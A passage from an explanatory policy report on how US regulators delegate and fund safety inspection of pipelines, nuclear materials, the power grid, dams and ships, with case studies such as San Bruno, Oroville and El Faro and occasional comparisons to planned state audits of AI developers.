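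Underground gas storage shows most clearly how PHMSA and the states divide the work. According to PHMSA's *State Programs*, there were 400 storage facilities in 2022. PHMSA handled all 220 interstate facilities. Of the 180 intrastate facilities, certified states regulated 93, states with agreements inspected 52, and PHMSA handled the other 35. At that time, ten states had certification for storage and four had agreements. PHMSA's *Appendix F* (2024) lists seven of each, because Kansas, Michigan and Mississippi had moved from certification to agreements. A state that no longer wants to enforce the rules, or no longer can, can therefore keep inspecting under an agreement.

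PHMSA has been less keen on interstate agents. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that PHMSA had signalled a move away from them as bigger budgets let it hire more of its own inspectors. GAO's *Interstate Pipeline Inspections* criticised PHMSA for not analysing its future inspection needs, so it couldn't know how many state inspectors it would want. Some states wanted to do more. Virginia's legislature passed a law in 2016 requiring its regulator to seek agent status for interstate gas lines, and the Maryland Public Service Commission also applied. GAO included an appendix on states that had applied unsuccessfully.

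A certified state that isn't an agent can ask to join an inspection of an interstate line, and since 2016 the secretary has had to allow it. This lets the state's inspectors see a pipeline that could harm its residents, but PHMSA decides when to inspect and what to do afterwards.

### What operators pay

Operators of gas transmission lines, hazardous liquid pipelines and liquefied natural gas (LNG) facilities pay the fee, whether the facilities are interstate or intrastate. Under the U.S. Code, the fee the secretary sets must be reasonably related to miles of pipeline, volume-miles (the volume carried multiplied by the distance), revenues, or some combination of these. The Supreme Court upheld the fee in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* in 1989.

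PHMSA charges pipeline operators by the mile and LNG operators by storage capacity. It calculates the gas transmission rate by dividing the share of programme costs it assigns to those lines by the number of miles in service. For fiscal year 2025, PHMSA's *Operator User Fee Assessment Information* (2025) gives rates of $462.87 per mile for gas transmission and $147.96 per mile for hazardous liquids. An LNG operator pays between $7,675 and $128,921, depending on its total storage.

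Suppose a company runs 1,000 miles of gas transmission line, 200 miles of oil pipeline and an LNG plant that holds 400,000 barrels. Its bill for 2025 would be:

- gas transmission: 1,000 × $462.87 = $462,870
- hazardous liquids: 200 × $147.96 = $29,592
- LNG, in the band from 300,001 to 500,000 barrels: $61,395
- total: $553,857

The company would have 60 days to pay. If it paid a year late, interest at 5% and a penalty at 6% would add about $61,000.

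Multiplying the published rates by the published mileage gives about $138 million from gas transmission operators and $33 million from hazardous liquid operators, so gas transmission operators pay about four-fifths of the pipeline total.

Miles of pipeline are easy to count, and a company can't easily move a pipeline to avoid the fee. But mileage is a crude measure of how much inspection a line needs. The owner of an old line under a suburb pays the same fee per mile as the owner of a new one across a desert. The statute has always allowed other bases for the fee, and in 1996 Congress ordered a study of whether mileage alone was the best one, but PHMSA still bills by the mile.

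Gas distribution companies don't pay the fee, although they run most of the network and their pipes account for most of what state inspectors look at. The law requires PHMSA to spend gas fees on gas safety and liquid fees on liquid safety, but it doesn't reserve transmission companies' fees for transmission lines. Transmission companies therefore help pay for inspecting other companies' pipes. They presumably pass much of the cost to their customers, including the distribution companies, so gas consumers may end up paying for inspections whichever companies are charged the fee.

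The gas rate rose nearly sevenfold between fiscal year 1998 and 2025, while consumer prices roughly doubled. It was $67.98 per mile in fiscal year 1998, according to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety User Fees* (1997), and $307.56 in a PHMSA notice that was online in 2016. Gas transmission mileage grew by only about 2% between 1998 and 2025, so existing operators absorbed almost all of the growth in costs.

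The liquid rate fell from $155.65 on the 2016 page to $147.96 in 2025. PHMSA collected more from liquid operators in total, but it spread the cost over about 29,000 more miles. Under a pro rata fee, a company's bill can rise or fall because of what other companies do.

### What Congress controls

PHMSA can spend pipeline user fees only to the extent that Congress allows in an appropriation law, so the fees don't free it from the annual budget process. The fees must be high enough to cover the activities they finance, but the total for a year can't exceed 105% of what Congress appropriated for those activities. The cap leaves a small margin for error and stops PHMSA from using the fees to expand on its own initiative.

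The limit stops the agency from charging operators whatever it likes, but a tight appropriation would restrict inspections even if every company were willing to pay more. The Congressional Research Service described persistent staffing shortfalls at PHMSA that affected its ability to conduct inspections and revise regulations.

Some of the money comes from the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund rather than fees. For fiscal year 2023, the U.S. Code authorised $162.7 million from fees and $28.7 million from the fund. The authorisation expired after that year, but Congress has continued to appropriate money.

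Two other charges apply to particular facilities. Operators of underground gas storage pay a separate fee that PHMSA can spend only on storage safety. A company that applies to build an LNG facility costing at least $2.5 billion must pay PHMSA's necessary expenses for reviewing the design against federal safety rules, so it pays for the work on its own application rather than a share of the whole programme.

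### How the money reaches the states

PHMSA uses part of its appropriation for grants to state programmes. It can pay up to 80% of what a state reasonably needs for staff, equipment and activities over the next calendar year, including any work as an interstate agent. In 2006, Congress raised this limit from 50%. The secretary divides the available money among the states, so a state gets 80% only if Congress provides enough for everyone.

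In practice, the states have received quite a bit less. PHMSA's *State Pipeline Safety Program Base and Underground Natural Gas Storage Grant Awards* (2025) includes these awards for natural gas programmes in 2025:

| State | Estimated cost | Grant | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | $1.95 million | $1.14 million | 58.4% |
| Arizona | $3.18 million | $1.86 million | 58.4% |
| California | $12.39 million | $6.94 million | 56.1% |
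| Colorado | $2.54 million | $1.46 million | 57.2% |

California had to find about $5.4 million elsewhere. At 80%, its share would have been about $2.5 million. A state can also charge operators itself. Texas charges an annual mileage fee, which the Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, explains in its *Pipeline Mileage Fee Courtesy Notice*. A company with transmission lines in Texas may therefore owe fees to both the state and federal governments.

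Sharing the cost gives a state some reason to spend carefully, but it also lets a state legislature weaken pipeline inspection by cutting the state's contribution. Until 2016, a state generally had to keep its spending at or above its average for the previous three years to receive a grant. Congress removed that condition, and the U.S. Code now requires only an assurance that the state will cover the remaining costs, a requirement the secretary can waive.

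### How PHMSA checks the states

State inspectors get the same training as federal ones, according to a presentation published by NARUC, the association of state utility regulators. PHMSA evaluates each state's programme every year, scores the state's annual progress report and periodically reviews how the state spent its grant. Each state must also submit a report with its certification, covering its inspections and every serious accident in the previous 12 months.

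If PHMSA is dissatisfied with a state's enforcement, it can start by withholding some or all of the grant. It can also reject the state's certification and take over safety oversight of its intrastate pipelines. It must first give the state notice and a chance for a hearing, but the state then has to prove that its enforcement is satisfactory. This puts PHMSA in a strong legal position, because a supervisor would normally have to prove its own case.

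The secretary may end any agreement that a state has broken, but must end an agreement covering interstate pipelines if that work has left a gap in the state's oversight of intrastate pipelines, or if the state's continued participation wouldn't promote safety. The state again gets notice and a hearing. The decision can't take effect for at least 15 days after publication, unless continuing the agreement would pose an imminent hazard.

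Taking work back from an interstate agent is also more practical than rejecting a big state's certification. PHMSA already enforces the rules on interstate lines and has inspectors who know them. If it rejected California's certification, it would need people to inspect one of the country's largest gas networks. The law lets PHMSA spend a rejected state's unused grant money on pipelines in that state, but trained inspectors would be harder to find quickly.

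It is hard to tell how well the checks work. PHMSA credits its oversight programmes with a 34% fall over twenty years in serious incidents, meaning those that cause a death or a hospital stay. The Congressional Research Service found no clear trend from 2014 to 2024, when pipelines caused an average of 11 deaths and 48 injuries a year. Neither finding separates the effect of inspection from that of better pipes or more careful excavation, or compares the states with PHMSA.

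### San Bruno and Merrimack Valley

In September 2010, a gas transmission line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, killing 8 people, injuring 60 and destroying 37 homes. California's Public Utilities Commission was responsible for the line's safety as a certified state regulator.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates pipeline accidents, traced the explosion to a badly welded section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956 and to the company's inadequate programme for finding and fixing weak pipes. In its 2011 report, the board named the commission's failure to detect that the programme was inadequate as a contributing cause.

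The commission had the legal power to do better, because federal law requires a state regulator to make a company revise its inspection and maintenance plan if the regulator decides the plan is inadequate for safe operation. The auditors in Illinois won't have this power to judge the adequacy of AI developers' plans. The board found that neither PG&E nor the commission used meaningful measures of how well the company's safety programme was working. Without such measures, an inspector can check that a plan exists and that staff follow it, but may not notice that it's a bad plan.

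The board also criticised the state and federal governments for exempting older pipelines from pressure tests, which probably would have exposed the defect. Title 49 still has a general rule that new standards for initial testing don't apply to existing pipelines. After the accident, California's commission ordered companies to test or replace transmission lines that had never had a proper test. PHMSA issued a rule in 2019 requiring operators to reconfirm the safe pressure of many older lines. Better state inspection alone wouldn't have solved this problem, because the exemption was in the rules the inspectors were enforcing.

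In the Merrimack Valley accident of September 2018, too much gas entered low-pressure distribution pipes in Massachusetts. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person, injured 21, damaged 131 structures and forced 30,000 people to leave their homes. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts had been replacing an old cast-iron main, but the lines that measured pressure were still attached to it. As the pressure in the disused main fell, the control equipment sent more gas into the new pipes.

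The safety board blamed the company's weak engineering management. Critics also asked whether Massachusetts had enough gas inspectors. More inspectors might not have prevented the accident, because someone would still have had to review the construction plan and notice the missing step. The state addressed that problem more directly by requiring a professional engineer to approve gas work that could endanger the public.

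In December 2020, Congress addressed the number of state inspectors in a law, one title of which is named after Leonel Rondon, the young man who died. A state seeking certification must now declare that it has enough qualified inspectors. It must calculate how many it needs with PHMSA's State Inspection Calculation Tool, taking into account the miles of pipe, the age of the gas distribution system, local geology and the amount of cast iron and bare steel. The state must also be able to review whether certain company plans and manuals are adequate. The law gave the secretary two years to turn these requirements into regulations.

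A workload formula makes it harder for a state to claim that a few inspectors can cover an old and dangerous network. But the formula doesn't fund more inspectors, and the states still pay well over 40% of the cost in the 2025 examples above.

### What the pending Pipeline Safety Act would change

The U.S. Senate has passed the *PIPELINE Safety Act of 2025* (S. 2975), which would renew the expired authorisation through fiscal year 2030 and set aside more money for the states. The table compares the amounts from operator fees in the last authorised year with those in the bill.

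| Fiscal year | Total from fees | Of which state grants | Grants as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (existing law) | $162.7 million | $69 million | 42% |
| 2026 | $185 million | $83.25 million | 45% |
| 2028 | $195.9 million | $88.15 million | 45% |
| 2030 | $207.4 million | $93.34 million | 45% |

The bill would also allow $13.5 million in grants from the oil spill fund in 2026, bringing that year's total to almost $97 million. The department announced $86 million in September 2025, so state programmes could receive about an eighth more if Congress appropriated the full amount. That would help pay for the extra inspectors that the 2020 law may require, but it probably wouldn't bring most states up to the 80% ceiling.

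Other sections of the bill cover how states use integrated inspections, in which inspectors check several sets of requirements together, and how state programmes to prevent digging damage are evaluated. If the bill lapses when this Congress ends in January, PHMSA and the states will keep depending on appropriations without a current authorisation.

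## How are nuclear and power-grid inspections delegated and paid for?

In the United States, government employees inspect nuclear sites, while private nonprofit organisations audit the power grid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, inspects power reactors itself and has delegated the inspection of most other users of radioactive material to the states. It charges companies by the hour for work specific to them, plus an annual fee that covers most of its other costs. A nonprofit corporation writes reliability and security standards for the grid, six regional bodies audit power companies against them, and a levy on electricity suppliers pays for both. Companies cannot choose their own inspector in either system, whereas AI developers can under the Illinois act.

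### States regulate hospitals while the NRC keeps the reactors

Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC sign an agreement that ends its authority over certain radioactive materials in a state so that the state can regulate them. Kentucky became the first "Agreement State" in March 1962, according to NRC's *Agreement State Program*. Indiana became the 41st on September 30, 2026. It took over 213 licences held by hospitals, universities, manufacturers, drilling companies and others, according to WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026). The NRC administers about 10% of the country's more than 18,000 licences for radioactive materials, according to WBAA, and Agreement States issue the rest.

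An Agreement State licenses and inspects users and punishes violations under its own law, much as a certified state does with local pipelines.

The boundary between state and NRC authority depends partly on how much nuclear material is involved. According to the NRC's notice (2025), Connecticut's agreement covers radioactive by-products, source material (uranium and thorium), and special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, "in quantities not sufficient to form a critical mass". A reactor needs a critical mass, which is the amount required to sustain a chain reaction, and the act separately reserves the construction and operation of reactors to the NRC. Connecticut therefore took responsibility for 104 licences while the NRC kept regulating the two operating reactors at the Millstone power station, as Nuclear News' *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of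 nuclear material* (2025) reported. The NRC also kept its authority to safeguard special nuclear material and to protect restricted data and the common defence and security.

One reason for this division is that a serious reactor accident could contaminate several states, while an accident with a hospital's radiation source would usually be a local problem. Reactors also need specialised inspectors, and with only 95 operating, it would be wasteful for each state to build its own team. Thousands of hospitals and industrial users are easier to inspect from nearby.

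### How the NRC checks the states

Before signing an agreement, the NRC must find that the state's programme is adequate to protect public health and safety and compatible with the NRC's own. It then reviews each programme periodically under the Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program. Reviewers examine matters such as staffing, training, whether inspections happen on time, and the quality of inspections and licensing decisions. A board of senior managers considers their findings.

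Under *Title 42, §2021* of the U.S. Code, the NRC can suspend or end an agreement after notice and a hearing. In an emergency, it can act immediately if the state does not. As with pipelines, a large state's programme would be hard to take back at short notice.

States partly fund their programmes with licence fees, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Indiana sets out to become an NRC agreement state* (2026). Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, said his state's agreement would bring lower fees, faster permits and a quicker response to incidents. Connecticut promised local regulators at no extra cost to taxpayers, according to Connecticut DEEP's *Governor Lamont Signs Agreement Giving Connecticut Oversight of Radioactive Materials* (2025).

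But many states lack the people to run such a programme. Sarah Sanderlin, chair of the Organization of Agreement States, told the NRC's commissioners that state shortages of staff, training, subject experts and resources had left gaps in some programmes. States have made up some of the shortage by helping one another, which Sanderlin called a crucial part of the national programme, but they can do this only while some states have people to spare.

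Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, worries that federal rules may become too weak. The NRC has proposed dropping the principle that companies should keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" even when it is already below the legal limit. Lyman told WBAA that a state couldn't set stricter rules to protect its workers. If so, Agreement States have less freedom than certified pipeline states, which can add to the federal minimum. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the wider overhaul as removing unnecessary reporting and administrative requirements, but that doesn't address Lyman's point about exposure.

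### Hourly charges and annual fees

Current law requires the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget from fees, apart from the cost of certain excluded activities. The requirement was 33% when annual fees began in fiscal year 1987. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists a budget of $971.5 million, of which $152.6 million was for excluded activities. After small billing adjustments, the agency had to collect $818.8 million in fees, or about 84% of its total budget. Taxpayers cover the excluded activities, including $24.9 million for overseeing and supporting Agreement States.

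The NRC charges service fees under Part 170 of its regulations for work it does for a particular company, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. It expected these fees to bring in $188.2 million. Annual fees under Part 171 cover the remaining $630.6 million, including the cost of general work such as research and writing rules.

The NRC's standard hourly rate is $337. The NRC calculates it by dividing $788.9 million in salaries, programme support and agency overheads by about 2.34 million hours of direct work. Salaries and benefits for the people doing that work account for about $154 of it. An inspection that took 200 staff hours would cost a company $67,400, and the NRC generally bills for contractors separately.

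The rate was $318 a year earlier. It rose because working hours fell by almost 9%, mainly after a wave of voluntary resignations, while the costs behind the rate fell by only 3.3%. One commenter questioned why agency support costs had barely changed when so many staff had left. The NRC replied that costs such as rent, security and information technology don't shrink in proportion to staff.

Companies applying to build advanced reactors pay the NRC a reduced rate of $154 an hour for certain work. Congress created this discount in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 by leaving support costs and overheads out of the rate. A commenter worried that existing reactor owners would make up the difference. The NRC answered that the act excludes those costs from fee recovery, so taxpayers pay them. The excluded costs came to $19.4 million in fiscal year 2026.

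For annual fees, the NRC sorts licensees into classes and divides each class's costs in its own way. Operating power reactors pay equal shares, whatever their size:

- $527.6 million ÷ 95 reactors = about $5.554 million each
- spent fuel storage and decommissioning fee = $325,000 each
- total = $5.879 million each

Small modular reactors would pay on a sliding scale, but none is operating yet. The NRC scores each type of fuel plant by the regulatory effort it requires. A plant that handles highly enriched uranium pays $5.83 million a year, compared with $1.98 million for one that handles only low enriched uranium. Hospitals and other users of radioactive materials pay fees based on the cost of processing their applications, the cost of each inspection and how often the NRC inspects them.

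Under this two-part system, a company pays more if its own plant needs more attention, but the NRC doesn't have to bill every hour of research to an individual customer. Annual fees, which are the shared portion, make up 77% of what the NRC collects, so a company's bill depends heavily on how many others share the costs.

### What happens when there are fewer payers

If a regulator's costs stay the same and one company leaves, the others must pay more. The table shows how three groups of payers fared between fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

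| Group | Payers | Annual fees due from the group | Example of one payer's annual fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating power reactors | 94 → 95 | $500.0 million → $527.6 million | $5,319,000 → $5,554,000 |
| Users of radioactive materials | About 2,300 → 2,200 | $46.7 million → $47.3 million | Industrial radiographer: $31,700 → $34,300 |
| Uranium recovery, excluding the Department of Energy | 1 → 1 | $27,700 → $50,300 | $27,700 → $50,300 |

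The number of reactors rose because the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status. Without Palisades, the other 94 reactors would each have owed about $59,000 more to cover the same $527.6 million. That is only about 1% of the fee because so many reactors share the total.

Among users of radioactive materials, total fees due rose by just over 1%, but a radiography company's fee rose by 8%. The NRC attributed the increases in this group mainly to higher transportation costs and to Connecticut's departure, which left fewer companies paying the NRC. Indiana's departure could have a bigger effect, since it removed about a tenth of the remaining licences. The average fee would rise by about 11% if the NRC's costs for the group didn't fall, or by about 8% if inspection costs fell in proportion to the number of licences and general costs stayed the same.

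Fees become unstable when very few companies are left to pay them, as has happened in uranium recovery. Most uranium recovery facilities are in Agreement States, and only one private company still pays the NRC's annual fee. That company's fee rose 82% in 2026 because the general costs assigned to this class increased. The rise would probably have been larger if the NRC hadn't moved some of the programme's costs into its excluded activities to keep the fees fair and stable. New York and Illinois could face a similar problem, since they will have only a handful of AI developers to bill.

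Congress has also said that, as far as practicable, the annual fee per reactor can't exceed its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, which is now $6.537 million. If costs stayed at $527.6 million, the fee would exceed that limit once 15 reactors had closed. The NRC would then have to cut its spending or get more money from taxpayers.

### The dispute over fee caps

In October 2026, the NRC began capping what it charges to review an application, following an executive order from President Trump. Each type of application has a maximum charge, and the agency can set a lower cap for a particular case. It can raise a cap only if the applicant causes a substantial delay or a significant increase in work that a diligent applicant could reasonably have avoided. The caps don't apply to inspections.

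Some commenters warned that staff might be reluctant to do work that could take a review over its cap, and that applicants would have a reason to cooperate slowly. The NRC disagreed, saying that caps will encourage staff to find important safety issues early and applicants to submit better applications. It also said it would continue a review if costs went over the cap, and that neither the applicant nor other companies would pay the excess.

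The promise to continue partly answers the objection, but the agency would still have to find the money, and its managers would know that further hours on the case would bring in no revenue. It is too early to say whether this will affect the quality of reviews.

### Private auditors for the power grid

Congress created the present system for the grid in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, develops mandatory standards for the bulk power system, mainly large power stations and high-voltage lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it doesn't write the standards itself.

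NERC delegates most of the auditing to six regional entities. One of them, ReliabilityFirst, audits the users, owners and operators of the system under the authority of NERC and FERC, according to its *2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026). A regional entity can find violations and propose penalties, which NERC and FERC can review. A power company's location generally determines which entity audits it, so the company can't choose a more lenient one.

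The money comes from "load-serving entities", the utilities and other companies that supply electricity to final customers. WECC's *Business Plan and Budget* describes how charges on these companies, called assessments and authorised by FERC, fund the regional entity for the western grid. Each supplier generally pays in proportion to the electricity its customers use. The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO) proposed to raise $26.7 million this way for 2027, according to its *Draft 2027 Business Plan and Budget Available for Review and Comment* (2026). A utility supplying 2% of the region's electricity would owe about $534,000, plus a share of NERC's own costs.

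The levy doesn't depend on how many audits a company undergoes or what the auditors find, which removes much of the auditor's financial reason to please the company it is examining. A company that owns power stations but supplies no final customers may undergo audits without paying the levy. Power companies can still influence the system by helping to draft NERC's standards and voting on them before they go to FERC.

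The budgets also go through several rounds of approval, so a regional entity can't decide on its own to charge power companies more when it wants to hire more auditors. The MRO publishes a draft for comment, then submits it to its own board, NERC's board and finally FERC. In its *Request of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2024), NERC asked FERC to accept the 2025 budgets and approve the assessments that would fund them. FERC accepted the 2026 budgets of NERC and all six regional entities in a single order on October 30, 2025, according to WECC.

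### Auditing software that keeps changing

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could disrupt the grid. A power company must first classify these systems as high, medium or low impact, according to how much damage their loss could do. Higher-impact systems have stricter requirements.

Much of what auditors examine changes between audits, and a list of approved software would soon go out of date, so the standards regulate how companies manage changes. For high-impact systems and many medium-impact ones, a company must check at least every 35 days whether newly released security patches apply to its equipment. It then has 35 days to install a relevant patch or adopt a plan to reduce the risk from the flaw. The company must also authorise changes to its important systems and, on high-impact ones, look for unauthorised changes at least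 every 35 days.

Auditors typically begin by asking the company for lists of equipment, staff and procedures. They choose a sample from these lists and ask for dated records about it. They might select 20 control-room computers and ask for every patch check on them over the past year, and for proof that someone approved each change. They also interview staff and may visit control centres. Because the records cover a period of time, a company can't pass just by fixing its systems the week before. Between audits, companies report their own violations, and regional entities can make spot checks.

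These are mostly compliance audits. A company could review every patch on schedule and still have a serious weakness nobody had noticed, and attackers can exploit a newly published flaw well before 35 days have passed. The standards require companies to assess the vulnerability of important systems, but the companies carry out or commission those assessments themselves. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office found that the standards didn't fully address the federal government's leading cybersecurity guidance, and warned that they might not account for a coordinated attack on many smaller sites. FERC agreed with the office's recommendations.

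The companies that pay the levy have complained more about cost. In July 2026, three groups representing publicly owned utilities and other users of the transmission system responded to NERC's draft budget by asking it to give more priority to affordability, tie spending to measurable performance and explain how growth in electricity demand would affect assessments (American Public Power Association, *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget*, 2026). The MRO's draft budget would use $1.6 million from reserves to limit the rise in its assessment to 1.9%, rather than about 8%. Drawing on reserves can cover a temporary rise in costs but not a permanently larger staff.

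The question about demand is harder because the levy depends on each supplier's share of electricity use. If NERC's budget stays the same while one utility's demand grows quickly, that utility will pay more and the others will pay less. If the new demand also makes the grid harder to protect, NERC may need a bigger budget, and a utility whose demand hasn't changed could pay more too.

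## What has happened when governments let private bodies inspect dams, ships and aircraft?

Private inspectors had examined the spillway at Oroville Dam, the cargo ship El Faro and the Boeing 737 MAX before each failed. In all three cases the owner or manufacturer paid the inspectors, and a federal agency was supposed to check their work. Boiler inspection has a better record, although insurance companies' employees do much of it.

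Private inspection fails less often than these cases suggest, because official inquiries follow disasters rather than successful inspections. The cases also don't show that public inspectors would have done better. California's inspectors missed the problems at San Bruno, and government engineers examined the Oroville spillway many times before it failed.

### Dams: consultants hired by the owner and approved by FERC

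FERC, which oversees the power grid's auditors, also licenses nonfederal hydroelectric dams. Section 10(c) of the Federal Power Act requires the dams' owners to follow FERC's safety rules. In 1965, FERC's predecessor used this power to make owners have independent consultants inspect their dams at least every five years. The requirement, now in Part 12D of FERC's regulations, covers dams above a certain height or storage capacity and others whose failure would endanger people. FERC's own engineers also inspect the dams.

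The owner chooses and pays the consultant. According to FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022), the consultant had to be a licensed engineer with at least ten years' relevant experience who hadn't worked for the owner in the previous two years. The owner sent FERC the consultant's résumé before the inspection and the report afterwards, and FERC could reject the report.

California's Department of Water Resources owns Oroville Dam, the tallest in the United States. On February 7, 2017, water broke up the concrete chute of the dam's main spillway. Managers limited the flow down the damaged chute, and the lake rose until it ran over an emergency spillway that had never been used. The dam held, but the hillside below the emergency spillway eroded so quickly that officials ordered nearly 188,000 people to leave.

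FERC required the department to commission an outside investigation, and two professional societies recommended the six investigators. The Independent Forensic Team (2018) found that the chute had cracked almost immediately after construction and that large amounts of water had flowed through the drains beneath it. Engineers first thought this unusual, then came to treat it as normal. FERC convened a separate panel to examine its own programme. In *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018), the panel counted eight Part 12 reports over nearly 45 years that had failed to address significant safety issues. It also found that consultants had treated parts of their reviews as "merely updates of existing information".

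A geological map made during construction showed a wide, deep zone of weak rock where the chute later failed, but the consultants' reports described the rock as competent or excellent. Hendron and colleagues concluded that some or all of the consultants hadn't read the original geology reports. The Independent Forensic Team found that consultants had copied some descriptions from one report to the next.

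The owner's staff made the same mistake about the emergency spillway. In 2005, outside groups questioned whether the hillside could withstand flowing water, and FERC asked the department to investigate. The department replied in a memorandum that the bedrock "will not erode", but the attached drilling records showed deep weathering. The forensic team found no sign that FERC noticed the contradiction. In a 2009 study, the department assumed that only 3 to 4 feet of the hillside could wash away, although the study's own table listed weathered material up to 36.5 feet deep. In 2017, water only 1.6 feet deep over the crest caused the emergency.

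Reviewers at Oroville came closest to finding the problem in 2014, during a potential failure mode analysis, in which a group of engineers lists the ways a dam could fail and judges how serious each one is. The group essentially identified the failure that began three years later, but ruled it out because they judged that it wouldn't cause an uncontrolled release of the reservoir. They may have been correct about that. But because they had asked whether the reservoir would escape, they gave too little thought to a broken spillway that could still force a city to evacuate.

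Both inquiries put more weight on how shallow the reviews were than on the fact that the owner paid for them. Each five-year review concentrated on what had changed since the last one, and the forensic team thought FERC's rules were ambiguous about how thorough the reviews should be. Owners treated the reviews as comprehensive but did not always pay for that much work. The team also thought it likely that no true spillway expert, among either the consultants or the regulators, had been significantly involved with Oroville's spillways before 2017.

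The consultants did catch some problems that FERC had let pass. The owner couldn't produce the original calculations showing that the spillway structures were stable, and FERC had accepted brief summaries instead. In 2014 the consultants said that proper analyses were needed. FERC then agreed to a schedule that put other studies first, so the analyses weren't ready when the spillway failed.

FERC's new rules took effect in April 2022. They keep the five-year interval but alternate a lighter periodic inspection with a comprehensive assessment, so each dam gets a comprehensive assessment every ten years. For that assessment, the team must review the original drawings, monitoring data and engineering analyses, and estimate the risk from each way the dam could fail. Consultants can no longer incorporate an earlier report by reference, and if they agree with an old analysis, they must explain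 why.

The owner now proposes a whole team at least 180 days before the inspection and must show that its members have the right expertise for that dam. Nobody may review their own earlier work. FERC can turn down a lead consultant if, for example, it has rejected one of that person's reports in the past five years. Some commenters worried that there were too few qualified people, but FERC expected the team requirement to help by giving junior engineers experience.

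The dam's owner still chooses and pays the consultants. Hendron and colleagues had also recommended a standing board of engineers that would re-examine five to ten completed reports each year and question the owners and consultants about them. FERC didn't include the board among the rule's four main changes. The board would have checked the quality of finished reports, whereas the new approval process mostly checks consultants' qualifications. Oroville's earlier consultants were qualified.

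### Ships: classification societies paid by shipowners

A classification society writes technical rules for ships and sends surveyors to check that ships meet them. Insurers and cargo owners used these societies' judgments long before governments did. International treaties now let a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, authorise a society to carry out official surveys. In the United States, section 3316 of Title 46 lets the Coast Guard delegate inspections to the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) and other societies it recognises.

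The Coast Guard lets private classification societies inspect ships under its Alternate Compliance Program, which it set up to reduce duplicate inspections. Six societies could do so at the time of the El Faro inquiry, according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*. The shipowner chooses one and pays it. The Coast Guard remains responsible for the ship's safety certificate, carries out its own examinations and is supposed to monitor the societies.

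El Faro, a 40-year-old American cargo ship, sank near the Bahamas on October 1, 2015, killing all 33 people aboard. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), the commandant said the captain's decision to sail close to a Category 3 hurricane was by far the most prominent cause. The ship's operator had also stopped helping its captains plan routes around storms, and better surveys wouldn't have changed either problem.

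The board investigating the sinking of El Faro blamed the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) and the Coast Guard for missing corrosion and other defects that contributed to the loss, WorkBoat reported. The Coast Guard's commandant wrote that ABS had repeatedly failed to uncover or resolve longstanding deficiencies that affected the safety of ships. After finding similar concerns about El Faro's sister ship and several others, the board widened its inquiry to the entire delegated inspection programme. MarineLink described the programme as a contributing factor in the sinking rather than a direct cause.

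The Coast Guard was poorly placed to catch a classification society's mistakes. The National Academies' *Strengthening U.S. Coast Guard Oversight and Support of Recognized Organizations* (2021) summarised the investigators' findings. The inspector who examined El Faro's machinery had no qualification in steam engines, and the Coast Guard had disbanded the centre that used to advise on such old ships. The staff who oversaw societies had no training in auditing a society's quality controls, and some inspectors didn't know the programme's requirements. The US Supplement, which sets out American requirements beyond the society's own rules, was four years out of date.

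The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the programme "is not effective in ensuring that vessels meet the safety standards", as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases its Final Report on the El Faro Tragedy*. It compared the case with the Marine Electric, which sank off Virginia in 1983, killing 31 of the 34 people aboard. Investigators found similar problems then. The commandant at the time refused to condemn delegation over poor surveys on one ship, and the commandant in 2017 took the same position.

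By then the Coast Guard had less choice about delegating inspections. The commandant wrote that delegation had gone from "an option to a necessity". The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) classed 92% of the country's deep-draft ships, so suspending it would have meant finding other surveyors for almost the whole fleet.

Most of the changes after El Faro strengthened the Coast Guard rather than the societies' independence from shipowners. The Coast Guard wrote new guidance for its inspectors, gave them a mobile app with ships' records, and developed courses on steam engines and safety management. It also replaced the separate supplements with a single one and asked for about 100 more inspector posts. In 2018, Congress required it to have an office dedicated to overseeing the societies and to publish an annual report on the condition of American ships. The National Academies recommended that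 the Coast Guard consider sending teams of highly experienced inspectors to assess its field offices, as it already does for its rescue boat crews.

Some shipowners have also changed classification societies when one ordered an expensive repair, hoping another would overlook it. The International Association of Classification Societies, whose members class most of the world's cargo tonnage, has a procedure to prevent this. The old society must tell the new one about overdue surveys and any repairs it has ordered. The new society can't give the ship a full certificate until the owner has completed the overdue items, and repairs that aren't yet due keep their original deadlines. The European Union has similar requirements for the societies it recognises, and tightened them after the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999.

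These rules keep the ship's problems on record when the owner changes societies. But an owner can still move to a society that will be more lenient in future, and a society outside the association may not follow the rules. Port authorities in Europe and Canada also inspect foreign ships and, under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, publish how often ships are detained for faults linked to each society. Ships classed by a society with a poor record are likely to be inspected more often, which gives owners a reason to avoid that society.

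Flag states gain a lot by delegating inspections. The larger classification societies have surveyors in ports around the world, so a ship doesn't have to come home to be inspected. Their surveyors also build expertise by seeing many ships of the same type. The US Coast Guard would struggle to build the same expertise in large cargo ships. It has more than 650 inspector posts, but most of the American vessels it inspects are small passenger boats and barges, and its military inspectors usually move about every three years.

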